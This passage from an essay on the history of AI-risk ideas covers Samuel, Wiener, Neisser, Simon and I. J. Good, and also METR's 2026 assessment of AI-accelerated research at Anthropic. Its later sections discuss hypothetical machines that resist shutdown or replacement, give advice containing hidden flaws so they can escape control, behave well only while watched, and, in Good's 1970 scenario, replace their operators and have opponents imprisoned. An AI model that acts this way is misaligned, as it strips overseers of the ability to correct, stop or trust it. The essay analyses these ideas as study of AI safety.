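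The phrase "subsidiary intentions" obscures this difference. If a machine derives a subgoal from the programmer's goal by the programmer's rules, Samuel would correctly count it as derived from the programmer's intentions, but the programmer may not intend it. Someone who asks a cleaner to clear the kitchen table does not intend the unopened letters to go in the bin, even though that does clear the table. The Logic Theorist's hopeless attempt to prove p came from its goal by a correct rule, and presumably nobody at RAND intended it. If every derived subgoal counts as the programmer's intention, "the program does what its programmer intends" is no longer reassuring, because it means only that it follows its program.

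### The proof about the isosceles triangle

In the 1960s people often cited a short geometrical proof as evidence that computers could be creative. It proves that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles at its base are equal. Euclid proved this by extending the equal sides and drawing further triangles. Many schoolbooks instead draw a line that cuts the top angle in half and show that the two halves of the triangle match.

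The short proof needs no extra lines. Call the triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC, and compare it with its mirror image, ACB:

1. Side AB of the triangle equals side AC of the mirror image.
2. Side AC of the triangle equals side AB of the mirror image.
3. The angle at A is the same in both.
4. Two triangles are congruent, meaning equal in all respects, if two sides and the angle between them are equal. So ABC and ACB are congruent.
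5. The angle at B in the triangle therefore equals the matching angle in the mirror image, which is the angle at C.

ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) explains that the proof treats the triangle and its mirror image as separate triangles in the deduction and as the same triangle in the conclusion.

Good (1962) cited this as an example of a program finding a better proof than its programmers would have thought of, though he added that programs had not yet produced much really original thought. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) opens by quoting a writer who wondered why none of the millions of children taught the usual proof had apparently found this one.

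However, Pappus of Alexandria had found the proof around the year 320, and a computer may not have rediscovered it. ThatsMaths reports that Deakin found a 1981 *New Yorker* interview in which Minsky said he had produced the proof himself "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". In other words, he worked through the steps of a possible program on paper, much as Simon's family had done with index cards for the Logic Theorist.

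Accounts that credit a computer with the proof disagree about which one. *Greek Geometry*, a history on the University of Illinois mathematics site, credits a machine programmed by scientists at MIT and adds that most of the machine's other theorems were uninteresting. Others credit a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter, a physicist at IBM, had working in 1959. His program may well have found the proof too, but as far as anyone can tell, Minsky was the first to produce it by following a program.

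Simulating the program by hand weakens the proof as evidence of machine creativity, because a person may pick the promising step without noticing that the rules would have allowed many others. A printout from a running program would rule this out.

If a program did find Pappus's proof, though, it would have followed its instructions. The rule about congruent triangles doesn't require the two triangles to be different, so a program that tries every pairing in the figure will eventually compare ABC with ACB. Its programmers would probably not have foreseen this, although they could have if they had noticed that the rule allows a triangle to be compared with itself, or had read Pappus.

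Whether the result is wanted depends on who judges it. Good was delighted with it. In the nineteenth century, the Oxford mathematician C. L. Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) mocked it by imagining Euclid objecting that it had "too much of the Irish Bull about it" (an Irish bull is a self-contradictory statement). At least one child found the proof in an examination, and the examiner marked it wrong. If the exercise was meant to make pupils practise drawing extra lines, the child had answered it without doing so.

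If so, the short proof and Samuel's wandering kings have a similar origin. In both cases the program does something that its instructions permit but its programmer did not think about. Whether people call the result original or a fault depends on whether they like it. A programmer could prevent both by using only programs whose every step is predictable, but such programs would be of little use for finding proofs. This makes it hard to build a machine that invents its own methods and is still completely reliable in pursuing the intended goal.

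When Wiener wrote that Samuel's program showed originality, he relied on the reports of people who had played it, and he conceded that it chose from a rigid list of features. The evidence that a program can show originality is much stronger now. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed.

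### What was left to disagree about

Separating the three meanings doesn't settle Samuel and Wiener's disagreement about whether programmers understand programs that learn. Wiener had written that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the machine's steps. Samuel denied this, arguing that the machine's conclusions are only logical consequences of its program and data. But as Turing had pointed out, people often don't understand the logical consequences of what they know, so Samuel's argument doesn't refute Wiener's claim.

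Even so, Samuel was probably right about the checkers program. He could look at the weights after any move, see which features were dominant, and take as long as he liked to work out why the program had gone wrong, as he did when bad play by its opponent misled it. But he was wrong to generalize from this to all learning machines, because it depended on having sixteen weighted features and a game he could pause. His remarks on neural nets suggest that he partly saw this.

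Wiener and Samuel also disagreed about how hard it is to state a purpose, though they hardly argued about it. Samuel wrote that nobody would deny Wiener's conclusion that the purpose put into the machine had better be the one we really desire. He compared this to setting a thermostat, where someone who wants the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit in the morning had better set it to 70 and not 32, and can then sleep without fearing that a genie in the furnace will decide 32 is better.

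A thermostat's purpose is about as easy to specify as any, because it is a single temperature, the owner knows what it should be, and a mistake soon becomes obvious. It is much less clear what number or formula would express victory in a war. McCarthy's airport example had already shown that even an ordinary trip involves wishes that nobody thinks to write down. Samuel had chosen checkers for his research because it has a definite goal, so his own work had given him little reason to think that specifying the goal could be the hard part.

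Samuel had the stronger argument on whether a machine might come to dominate people by a will of its own. Wiener had not explained how a machine would acquire its own interests, and Samuel was entitled to ask for a mechanism. But Samuel's argument does not answer most of Wiener's cases, such as the bottle factory, whose owner goes bankrupt even though the factory has no will.

### Samuel's later views

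Samuel kept to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists, where he wrote that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He distinguished work aimed at understanding intellectual processes, such as search and planning, from work on random nets meant to imitate the brain, and in his summary he gave the same reassurance about the whole field. He also expected AI to reduce technological unemployment, and he thought some perplexing problems ought "in all justice" to be handed over to machines.

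Samuel came back to Wiener almost twenty years later, when P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him in 1981 to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) told Masani that it had been very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener as much as he did. He praised the early paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he found "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In another passage among his drafts, he wrote that Wiener's followers were doing science and civilization a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

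In the early paper, Wiener wrote that machines were far less complex than the human organism. He concluded that their dangers came from our own stupidities and shortcomings, to which machines merely gave a material form, rather than from "an independent will and purpose". Samuel's first version of *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), dated 3 March, quotes this without endorsing it. In the next day's version, Samuel added that although computers had become more complex, "the conclusion is still valid".

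Wiener based the conclusion on the machine's simplicity, but Samuel had just explained that computers were no longer so simple. Samuel must therefore have had another reason for accepting it, presumably his old argument that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer. He also seems not to have noticed how much he was conceding, since the bottle factory and a war machine that wins on points but loses the country can both fairly be described as machines that give a material form to human stupidity.

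Samuel's claim that events had proved Wiener wrong is also weaker than it seems. Wiener's main warning applied only to machines that nobody can stop in time, such as one that decides when to start a nuclear war, and by 1981 no government had let a learning machine make that decision.

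## Whether a program could have motives: Neisser and Simon

Samuel had argued that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who had written about pattern recognition with Oliver Selfridge of MIT, thought programmers supplied too few. In "The Imitation of Man by Machine", which *Science* published on 18 January 1963, he argued that programs are poor judges of human affairs because they think with only one motive, while people think with many at once. Simon answered in 1967 with a theory of how a mind that does one thing at a time could still have several motives.

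### Neisser's objection

Neisser thought that people who expect machines to think as humans do misunderstand human thought. He named three characteristics of human thinking that he did not find in any existing or planned program. Simon (1967) quotes them in full in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*.

Neisser wrote that human thinking always takes place in, and contributes to, "a cumulative process of growth ...". Someone who chooses a school for a child draws on their own years at school, and making the choice will affect later decisions about quite different things. Samuel's checkers program also changed with experience, but only in how it scored board positions.

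Neisser also held that thinking is closely tied to emotions and feelings from the beginning and never entirely loses that tie. For example, a child who learns to count sweets usually wants them.

Neisser's last point was that almost all human activity serves "a multiplicity of motives at the same time". Simon gave the example of a speaker who wants to inform an audience but may also want to please it, impress it or earn its love, and who keeps adjusting the talk to the listeners' faces. According to Burck's Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Neisser thought this was true even of people who believe they are concentrating on a single thing. He doubted that programmers could readily add such motives to a problem-solving program as a "supplementary heuristic".

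Neisser concluded, in a passage that Hong quotes, that if machines really thought like people, "there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men". He thought computers' shallow motivation did no harm in technical work, where success is fairly simple to define. But it became extremely important when people used computers to make social decisions, because the standards for such decisions are as subtle as human thinking itself. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but Neisser thought they could trust a computer only in situations its programmer had anticipated.

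Burck gives an example from two other contributors to *Science*, David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler. A computer that plots a new highway from physical factors may send it through a place that the road will make ugly. A human planner might object even if nobody had listed ugliness as a factor, because the planner cares about places for reasons other than routing roads.

Some researchers thought Neisser was asking for the wrong thing. One of them told Burck that a computer could certainly be made to act "just as foolishly as any human being". Burck took this to mean that nobody may want to give a machine irrelevant emotions when its great merit is single-mindedness. Some military strategists said much the same about people. Herman Kahn thought emotion was good for prompting action but rarely good for guiding it.

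This is a fair reply to anyone who wants machines to imitate people in every respect. But the planner's dislike of an ugly road is relevant to the job, because it is part of what makes one route better than another. Somebody has to decide which motives are irrelevant before removing them, and this judgment is a large part of making a social decision.

### One thing at a time

Simon called Neisser's views perceptive and informed. He agreed that emotions played almost no role in existing programs and that most of them seemed to have a single top-level goal. He wrote that his subject was the behaviour of humans, "not the capabilities of computers". Still, he described the mind as an information-processing system, in terms close to those of a program, and claimed that this description would meet Neisser's points about emotion and multiple motives. He left the question of growth to another paper.

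Simon assumed that the human nervous system is basically a serial processor, one that does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second, about as long as the simplest reflex takes, its processes can affect only about seven familiar symbols, such as digits or short words. Part of his evidence was the everyday fact that people can attend to very little at once. He also argued that if interdependent parts of a mind work simultaneously, something has to coordinate them, and that coordinator will work serially. For example, people can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only if they keep the two movements in step.

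The simplest way to run such a processor is with a hierarchy of goals. Simon's example is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. Its steps are to walk the length of a block, cross the intersection, check whether this is the 1400 block, and repeat if it isn't. Walking the length of a block is itself a smaller program that alternates left and right steps until the block ends. Such a hierarchy has the single-mindedness that Neisser had noticed, because every step serves the program at the top, just as every subgoal in the General Problem Solver serves the main goal.

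A processor like this needs rules for ending work on a goal, or one goal could occupy it forever. Simon listed four, which a person looking for a restaurant might use as follows:

- *Achievement:* the person finds the restaurant a friend recommended and stops looking.
- *Satisficing:* the person takes the first place that seems good enough.
- *Impatience:* after twenty minutes, the person settles for the best place so far.
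- *Discouragement:* the person has tried every street nearby without success and gives up.

Simon described two ways a serial processor could serve several goals. First, it can queue them or give each a regular share of time, as people do with sleep. Second, it can test a single course of action against several criteria. A hungry gentleman, for example, dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained, cooked roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as "the goal". In deciding when the man has finished, dining in a dinner jacket is as much his goal as satisfying his hunger.

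### An interruption

A queue works only if every need can wait its turn, so Simon added a noticing process that runs continuously, or nearly so, alongside the main program and can interrupt it. He distinguished three kinds of event that trigger an interruption: sudden events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise; bodily needs; and memories that arouse anxiety.

For bodily needs, Simon proposed that each drive grows stronger the longer a person goes without satisfying it, and that it becomes urgent at a certain threshold. The body stores less water than food, relative to what it uses, so thirst grows faster. Suppose thirst rises by 10 points an hour and hunger by 6, and each becomes urgent at 60 (the numbers are invented). Someone who last ate and drank at 8 in the morning sets out for the 1400 block shortly before 2 in the afternoon:

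1. At 1.55 thirst stands at just over 59. Getting a drink is already a goal, but it waits in the queue behind the walk.
2. At 2.00 thirst reaches 60. The noticing process stops the walking program in the middle of a block and starts a program for finding water.
3. The person drinks at the first fountain, which is good enough, and the water program ends. Thirst falls to zero.
4. The walking program resumes where it stopped. Hunger is at about 36 and will not become urgent until 6.00.

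If a car had swerved towards the person as they walked to the fountain, the noticing process would have interrupted the search for water too. Drinking and jumping out of the way come from needs outside the hierarchy that was in control, since nothing in the goal of reaching the 1400 block leads to either.

Simon equated much of what people call emotional behaviour with interruption. A sudden noise, for example, replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the body, and usually produces a feeling such as fear. He thought that most interruptions were useful, and that they caused trouble mainly when they were so persistent that a person could not finish responding to any of them. Interruptions become less frequent with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist has a single program for talking and keeping balance.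 Simon used the same idea to explain why dealings with other people are so emotional, since people are the most active and unpredictable part of one another's surroundings.

### How much of the objection Simon met

Simon showed that the mechanism for multiple motives presents no difficulty in principle. Programmers can write queues, thresholds and lists of criteria, and some already had. The chess programs he had worked on chose moves based on the safety of pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's mobility. EPAM, a program that modelled how people memorise syllables, could interrupt its learning when the next syllable appeared. But Simon did not report a program that combined all these mechanisms, and he was too optimistic in writing that this could "readily be done". When Beaudoin and Sloman planned such a program 24 years later, in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991),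 they still called it a first attempt to combine so many of the relevant processes.

Simon answered the point about emotion only in part. He explained how fear changes what a person does next, but said he would largely ignore bodily arousal and feelings, and he admitted that his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion of listening to music. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, developed a related view, in which emotions can arise when fulfilling or violating one motive disturbs the processes that other motives produce. If that is right, a robot with enough motives could have emotions of this kind without a separate part for them, though this leaves open whether it would feel anything.

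It is harder to say whether a program's ranking of its motives would resemble a person's. Simon's thresholds determine when thirst should interrupt a walk, but not whether a drink matters more than helping a friend who has fallen over. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish a motive's importance from its urgency, which depends on how soon it will be too late to act on it. They argue that people can often rank their motives only partially, because they have no common scale for comparing, say, staying healthy with keeping on good terms with others.

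Their own design shows that a ranking of priorities can easily work in a program and still differ from a human one. In it, a robot nursemaid looks after robot babies, which can fall into ditches, run out of battery or injure each other. The nursemaid cannot respond to every problem, so it is designed to keep as many babies well as possible and, other things being equal, to favor those that are older, faster and healthier, whereas many human nurses would start with the sickest.

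Simon wrote that if the models seemed more single-minded than people, this was largely because researchers had oversimplified the content of the criteria, not because the models lacked the necessary mechanisms. This concedes much to Neisser, whose worry about social decisions was about the criteria. A machine with the gentleman's hunger and table manners but no criterion about the law might steal the beef, because its criteria would have the same kind of gap as McCarthy's airport goal. People pick up most of these criteria by growing up among other people, so the content missing from Simon's models probably depends on the growth that he had left to another paper.

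### Goals, motives and caring

Neisser and his critics used "motive" for several things, and a machine might have one without the others. The General Problem Solver has a goal, which is a stored description that it works towards, and Good remarked that even homing missiles behave as if motivated. A program has competing motives if it has several goals that do not all derive from one main goal, and a way of deciding which one controls it. Simon's theory describes such a system, and he defined motivation as whatever controls attention at a given time. Caring requires more, because the outcome has to matter to the system itself.

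The philosopher John Haugeland, who coined the name "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence" for symbolic AI, thought that computers "don't give a damn", as Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reports. In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he says that people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Someone might reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this idea "absurd, and even vile", which is more of a protest than an argument. But he is right that an interruption like Simon's is not a refusal, since the walker who stops for water has not judged that the walk is wrong.

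People have to get a machine's goal right whether or not the machine cares about it. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 2018 that robots certainly won't want to take over society, because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", as The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) recalled. Conscious Entities' blog post *meh bots* (2018) agrees that no current computer has motives like ours but suggests that she may not have engaged enough with the possibility of a takeover. The sorcerer's broom flooded the house without wanting to in Boden's sense.

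If a machine has competing motives, its designers also have to get the priorities right. A machine might have a good motive for protecting bystanders and still do harm because another motive usually takes priority. A well-chosen interruption can make a machine safer, for instance if it always stops what it is doing when it detects smoke, but like Wiener's failsafe devices, this only works for dangers that someone foresaw. Caring might help with the others. A person who cares about the neighbours will often notice unforeseen dangers to them, and Neisser's remark about unexpected circumstances seems to depend on something like this. But caring doesn't guarantee safety, since people can also care about the wrong things.

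Neisser thought machine motives were a danger because they were too few and too shallow for the decisions people might hand over to machines. He did not discuss machines with harmful motives of their own. His comparison with people is also less reassuring than it sounds, since people have plenty of reason to fear one another, and a machine with the full range of human motives would presumably have ambition and spite too.

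Simon's theory supplies part of what was missing from Wiener's argument with Samuel, an account of how a machine might come to have interests that compete with its task, though his paper does not discuss any danger. In Simon's system, drives come from the organism's needs and can interrupt whatever it is doing. If engineers built a robot this way and gave it a drive to recharge when its battery ran low, it would sometimes abandon its user's work to do so. Samuel could still say that the drive came from the programmer, but the user who assigned the work might not know about it. Because Simon was explaining people, who already have drives, he did not need to ask which drives a machine should be given.

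## Docility and motivation: Good's ultraintelligent machine

In a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, I. J. Good had already said which drive he would give a machine. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings. His requirement changed each time he returned to the subject. In 1962 the machines had to be properly motivated, in 1965 the first of them had to be docile, and in 1970 people had to monitor the machines' motivation.

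### A short transition

Most of the lecture was about perceptrons, networks of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. The first contribution Good credited to Rosenblatt was choosing a good name. Good thought the approach was reasonable to try but found it hard to discover what Rosenblatt had achieved.

Near the end, Good wrote that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million. He predicted an "explosion" once such a machine existed, after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He also thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size, so people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. According to lukeprog, John von Neumann had described a similar threshold in 1949, saying that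 automata can build more complex automata only above a critical size and can build only simpler ones below it.

Good valued work on general-purpose computers, including the checkers programs and theorem provers, for the unusual reason that he thought it would lengthen the short transition and give people a chance to adapt. That seems sensible, since people will probably manage good machines better if they have lived with mediocre ones for some years.

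Good's definition of learning helps explain why he cared about the aim. He held that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it tends to improve the procedure in the light of experience. It can also learn to improve the way it improves the procedure, and so on. But the aim stays the same at every level, as piece advantage did in Samuel's checkers program. On this definition, a machine that started with the wrong aim would only get better at pursuing that aim.

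Good did not explain how to give a machine the aim of serving people, or what would count as serving them. The machines in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" had almost exactly this aim, and they lobotomised people who resisted their help.

### One oracle under the United Nations

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a route to an ultraintelligent machine. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

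Good thought that ultraintelligent machines, "properly 'motivated'", could make useful political and economic suggestions. These would be needed to deal with problems the machines themselves would cause, since eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation and the efficient robots they designed would lead to unemployment. Some people objected that a machine can't be motivated if it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Good answered that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. The missile comparison is enough for a machine that only has to pursue a target, but it doesn't explain what it means to be "properly" motivated, since a missile behaves in the same way whoever aims it.

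Good wanted there to eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government and added "Oracles of the world unite!"

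The two machines in the joke merge because they have decided to, so the governments that built them do not control them, and nothing in the story makes them answer to the United Nations afterwards. Good may have expected them to choose well, but then the world would be relying on the machines' motives rather than on anyone's control.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the best hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses, but he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

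### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper's most famous paragraph almost always omit this sentence. Barrat thinks Good meant that only better thinking could save people from problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. Good offered little support for the claim beyond saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

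Good was less confident about the machine's value. He assumed that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant.

If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, a machine with an even chance of turning out well has an expected value of zero. Raising that chance from 50% to 51% would be worth 2% of a megakeynes, or 20,000 Keyneses. Good's unit therefore implies that people should spend a great deal on making the machine more likely to turn out well, and it gives much less support to building the machine early.

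The famous paragraph contains an argument in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
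5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step in Good's argument is a definition, so the only question is whether anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it fairly probable that if someone could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He didn't derive this figure, and probably couldn't have. Still, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

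The second step is true of the thinking that goes into design, but engineers also build and test prototypes. Good wrote that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would take speculation, theory and experiment. A cleverer designer needs fewer experiments but probably can't do without them, and some experiments can't be sped up.

The third step is stronger than it first appears. If the best machine people can design is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than their best effort, and so better than itself. This fails if no better machine is possible, or if the makers got further than their understanding would normally have taken them, for example by training a large network and getting lucky. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a trained network, so the second exception matters for his argument.

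Good's "could" also leaves open whether the machine would design a better one. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He answered, as he had in 1962, that a selfish machine could instead improve itself gradually and "out of all recognition". Improvement might continue this way, but people who had arranged to control the original machine might not be able to control the unrecognisable one.

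### From one better machine to an explosion

The fourth step needs more than a machine that designs a better machine. The improvements have to keep coming, and they have to stay large. In the table, each machine designs the next, and a single invented number stands for ability:

| Machine | Every gain is 50% | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.50 | 1.50 |
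| Third | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| Fourth | 3.38 | 2.11 |
| Fifth | 5.06 | 2.24 |
| Sixth | 7.59 | 2.31 |

Each machine in both columns designs a better one, so Good's third step holds throughout, but the numbers in the last column never reach 2.4, however many generations follow. The speed of growth also depends on how long each redesign takes. If every generation takes a year, the middle column describes fast but steady growth. If the first redesign takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, any number of generations will fit into two years, at least until the process reaches a physical limit.

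Good therefore needed a premise comparing how quickly improvements become harder to find with how quickly the machines become better at finding them. He wrote "unquestionably" instead of supplying one. In 1962 he had made a more modest claim, explaining that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before. A short burst of progress that then levelled off would satisfy that definition.

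The first ultraintelligent machine would leave human intelligence far behind even without an intelligence explosion, because by definition it far surpasses every person intellectually. People would therefore have to face the question of control even if the machine never designed anything.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

There is now some direct evidence about machines that help design their successors. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators think most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, comes from AI helping with the research.

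Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included other developers' models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about complex real-world work.

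The estimate supports a weaker version of Good's third step, in which machines that are not ultraintelligent help people design better ones. It also counts against his expectation in 1959 that machines would be of little use until just before the explosion. In 1965 he predicted that, in the years before the first ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working in very close partnership would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats. The work at Anthropic is closer to that prediction.

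It does not establish the fourth step. A rate of progress that doubles once and then stays there is not an explosion, just as the second machine in the table is equally good in both columns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three stages:

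1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress goes up with the square root of labour, so the labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
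3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, she guesses that AI now speeds up the researchers' work about ten times.

The third stage corresponds to the premise missing from Good's argument. Because discoveries keep getting harder, AI has to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. Better models help more, and if their help grows faster than the difficulty, the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. If the help grows more slowly than the difficulty, progress slows again.

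The evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence for the first possibility. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether an explosion will follow.

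A rate of improvement also does not show whether a machine is docile. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

### Docility and the right aims

"Docile" comes from a Latin word for someone who is easy to teach, and it now usually means easy to manage. Good didn't define the word, but he wrote that the machine had to be docile enough to "tell us how to keep it under control", so he expected people to learn the method of control from the machine. Similarly, he thought the machine would need to be good at language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor.

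People can rely on the machine's advice about control only if it is already docile. A machine that meant to escape could recommend a method with a hidden flaw, and by definition it would be much better than any person at devising one. Its advice could still be useful, because checking a method is often easier than inventing it, but people who tested the method for ordinary faults might not find a way around it that the machine had deliberately concealed.

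A docile machine lets people direct, correct and stop it, whatever it is working on, while a machine with the right aims works to bring about what people value. Wiener's bottle factory had a bad aim but was docile, since the owner could have stopped production on any day of those six months. A machine that runs a city's water supply could have a good aim without being docile. It might care as much about clean water as the residents do, yet refuse to let engineers replace it because it has worked out that the new system is worse.

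Docility matters mainly because people usually can't be sure that a machine's aims are right. It lets them step in when an aim turns out to be wrong, which reduces the harm from the mistake. But a docile machine is only as good as the person who directs it, which is presumably why Good wanted to put his oracle under the United Nations.

Later work on corrigibility, the modern name for a system's openness to correction, suggests that it is hard to make docility one of a machine's aims. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who considered a machine that maximises a numerical score and has a button that shuts it down. If shutdown scores too low, the machine will resist it. If shutdown scores too high, the machine will try to get people to press the button. If the designers balance the scores so that the machine is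 indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they go badly.

Good's proviso also covers only the first machine. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and wrote "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The first machine would therefore have to be docile and also build docile successors, including ones much cleverer than itself.

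### Networks instead of symbols

None of the five steps is about how the machine works, so the argument does not rest on symbolic AI. Good himself mostly favoured neural networks. In a 1996 interview that Barrat quotes, he recalled thinking that they were "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". In the 1965 paper he went further, expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer attached for the operations that people could formalise.

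One of Good's reasons was that designers who made a machine translate everything into a formal language would first have to solve all the problems of semantics, while a network might learn what words mean through reward and punishment, as a child does. His predicted dates were far too early, but his description of a large neural network with a strong command of language fits today's leading systems fairly well.

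Good's choice of a network makes docility harder to check. Anyone could print out the General Problem Solver's goal and read it. In Good's network, a connection would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger if it contributed to a success, and one step weaker if it went unused for long enough. Nobody would have written down the resulting aim, which would be spread over an enormous number of connections.

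### The power switch

By 1970 Good was no longer relying on the machine to explain how to control it. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he now argued against people who thought that being ready to switch off the power would be enough. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine first recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs. It then replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

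In the early stages of this story, the machine only gives advice, and people follow the advice because it looks reasonable. The switch works throughout, but the machine changes who controls it and whether they want to use it. Wiener had worried that people would act too late because the machine was too fast for them, but Good's operators have plenty of time.

The story needs a machine that tries to avoid being switched off, but the passage doesn't explain why it would. Samuel could have asked for a mechanism here, as he did with Wiener. One possible mechanism, which Burden attributes to the later researcher Stephen Omohundro, is that a machine can't achieve any goal if it no longer exists, so it could resist being switched off without fearing death.

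Good concluded that people should watch the machines' motives, "if possible", as closely as they ought to watch those of politicians. He was probably right to add "if possible". Voters judge politicians' motives mainly by their actions over many years, and the politicians know that voters are watching. A machine that knew it was being watched could also behave well for as long as that was useful, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of good motives.

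Good proposed an association to study the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued that even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

In the same paper, Good wrote that if machines replaced people altogether and couldn't be conscious, they would leave a "zombie world", complex but pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave this world a utility of zero. He preferred it to societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, because he thought their utility was negative. By this reckoning, human survival is valuable only if enough people have lives worth living, which is in tension with the opening sentence of his 1965 paper.

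Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" in that opening sentence should be "extinction".

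## Whether human values can be written as rules

Good wanted machines to aim to serve human beings, but he never wrote out what serving them would involve. Someone would have to do so for a symbolic program, because such a program acts only on what people have stated in its symbols. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics of AI made three claims that are easy to confuse: that people cannot write their values down, that machines cannot apply them, and that machines ought not to apply them even if they can.

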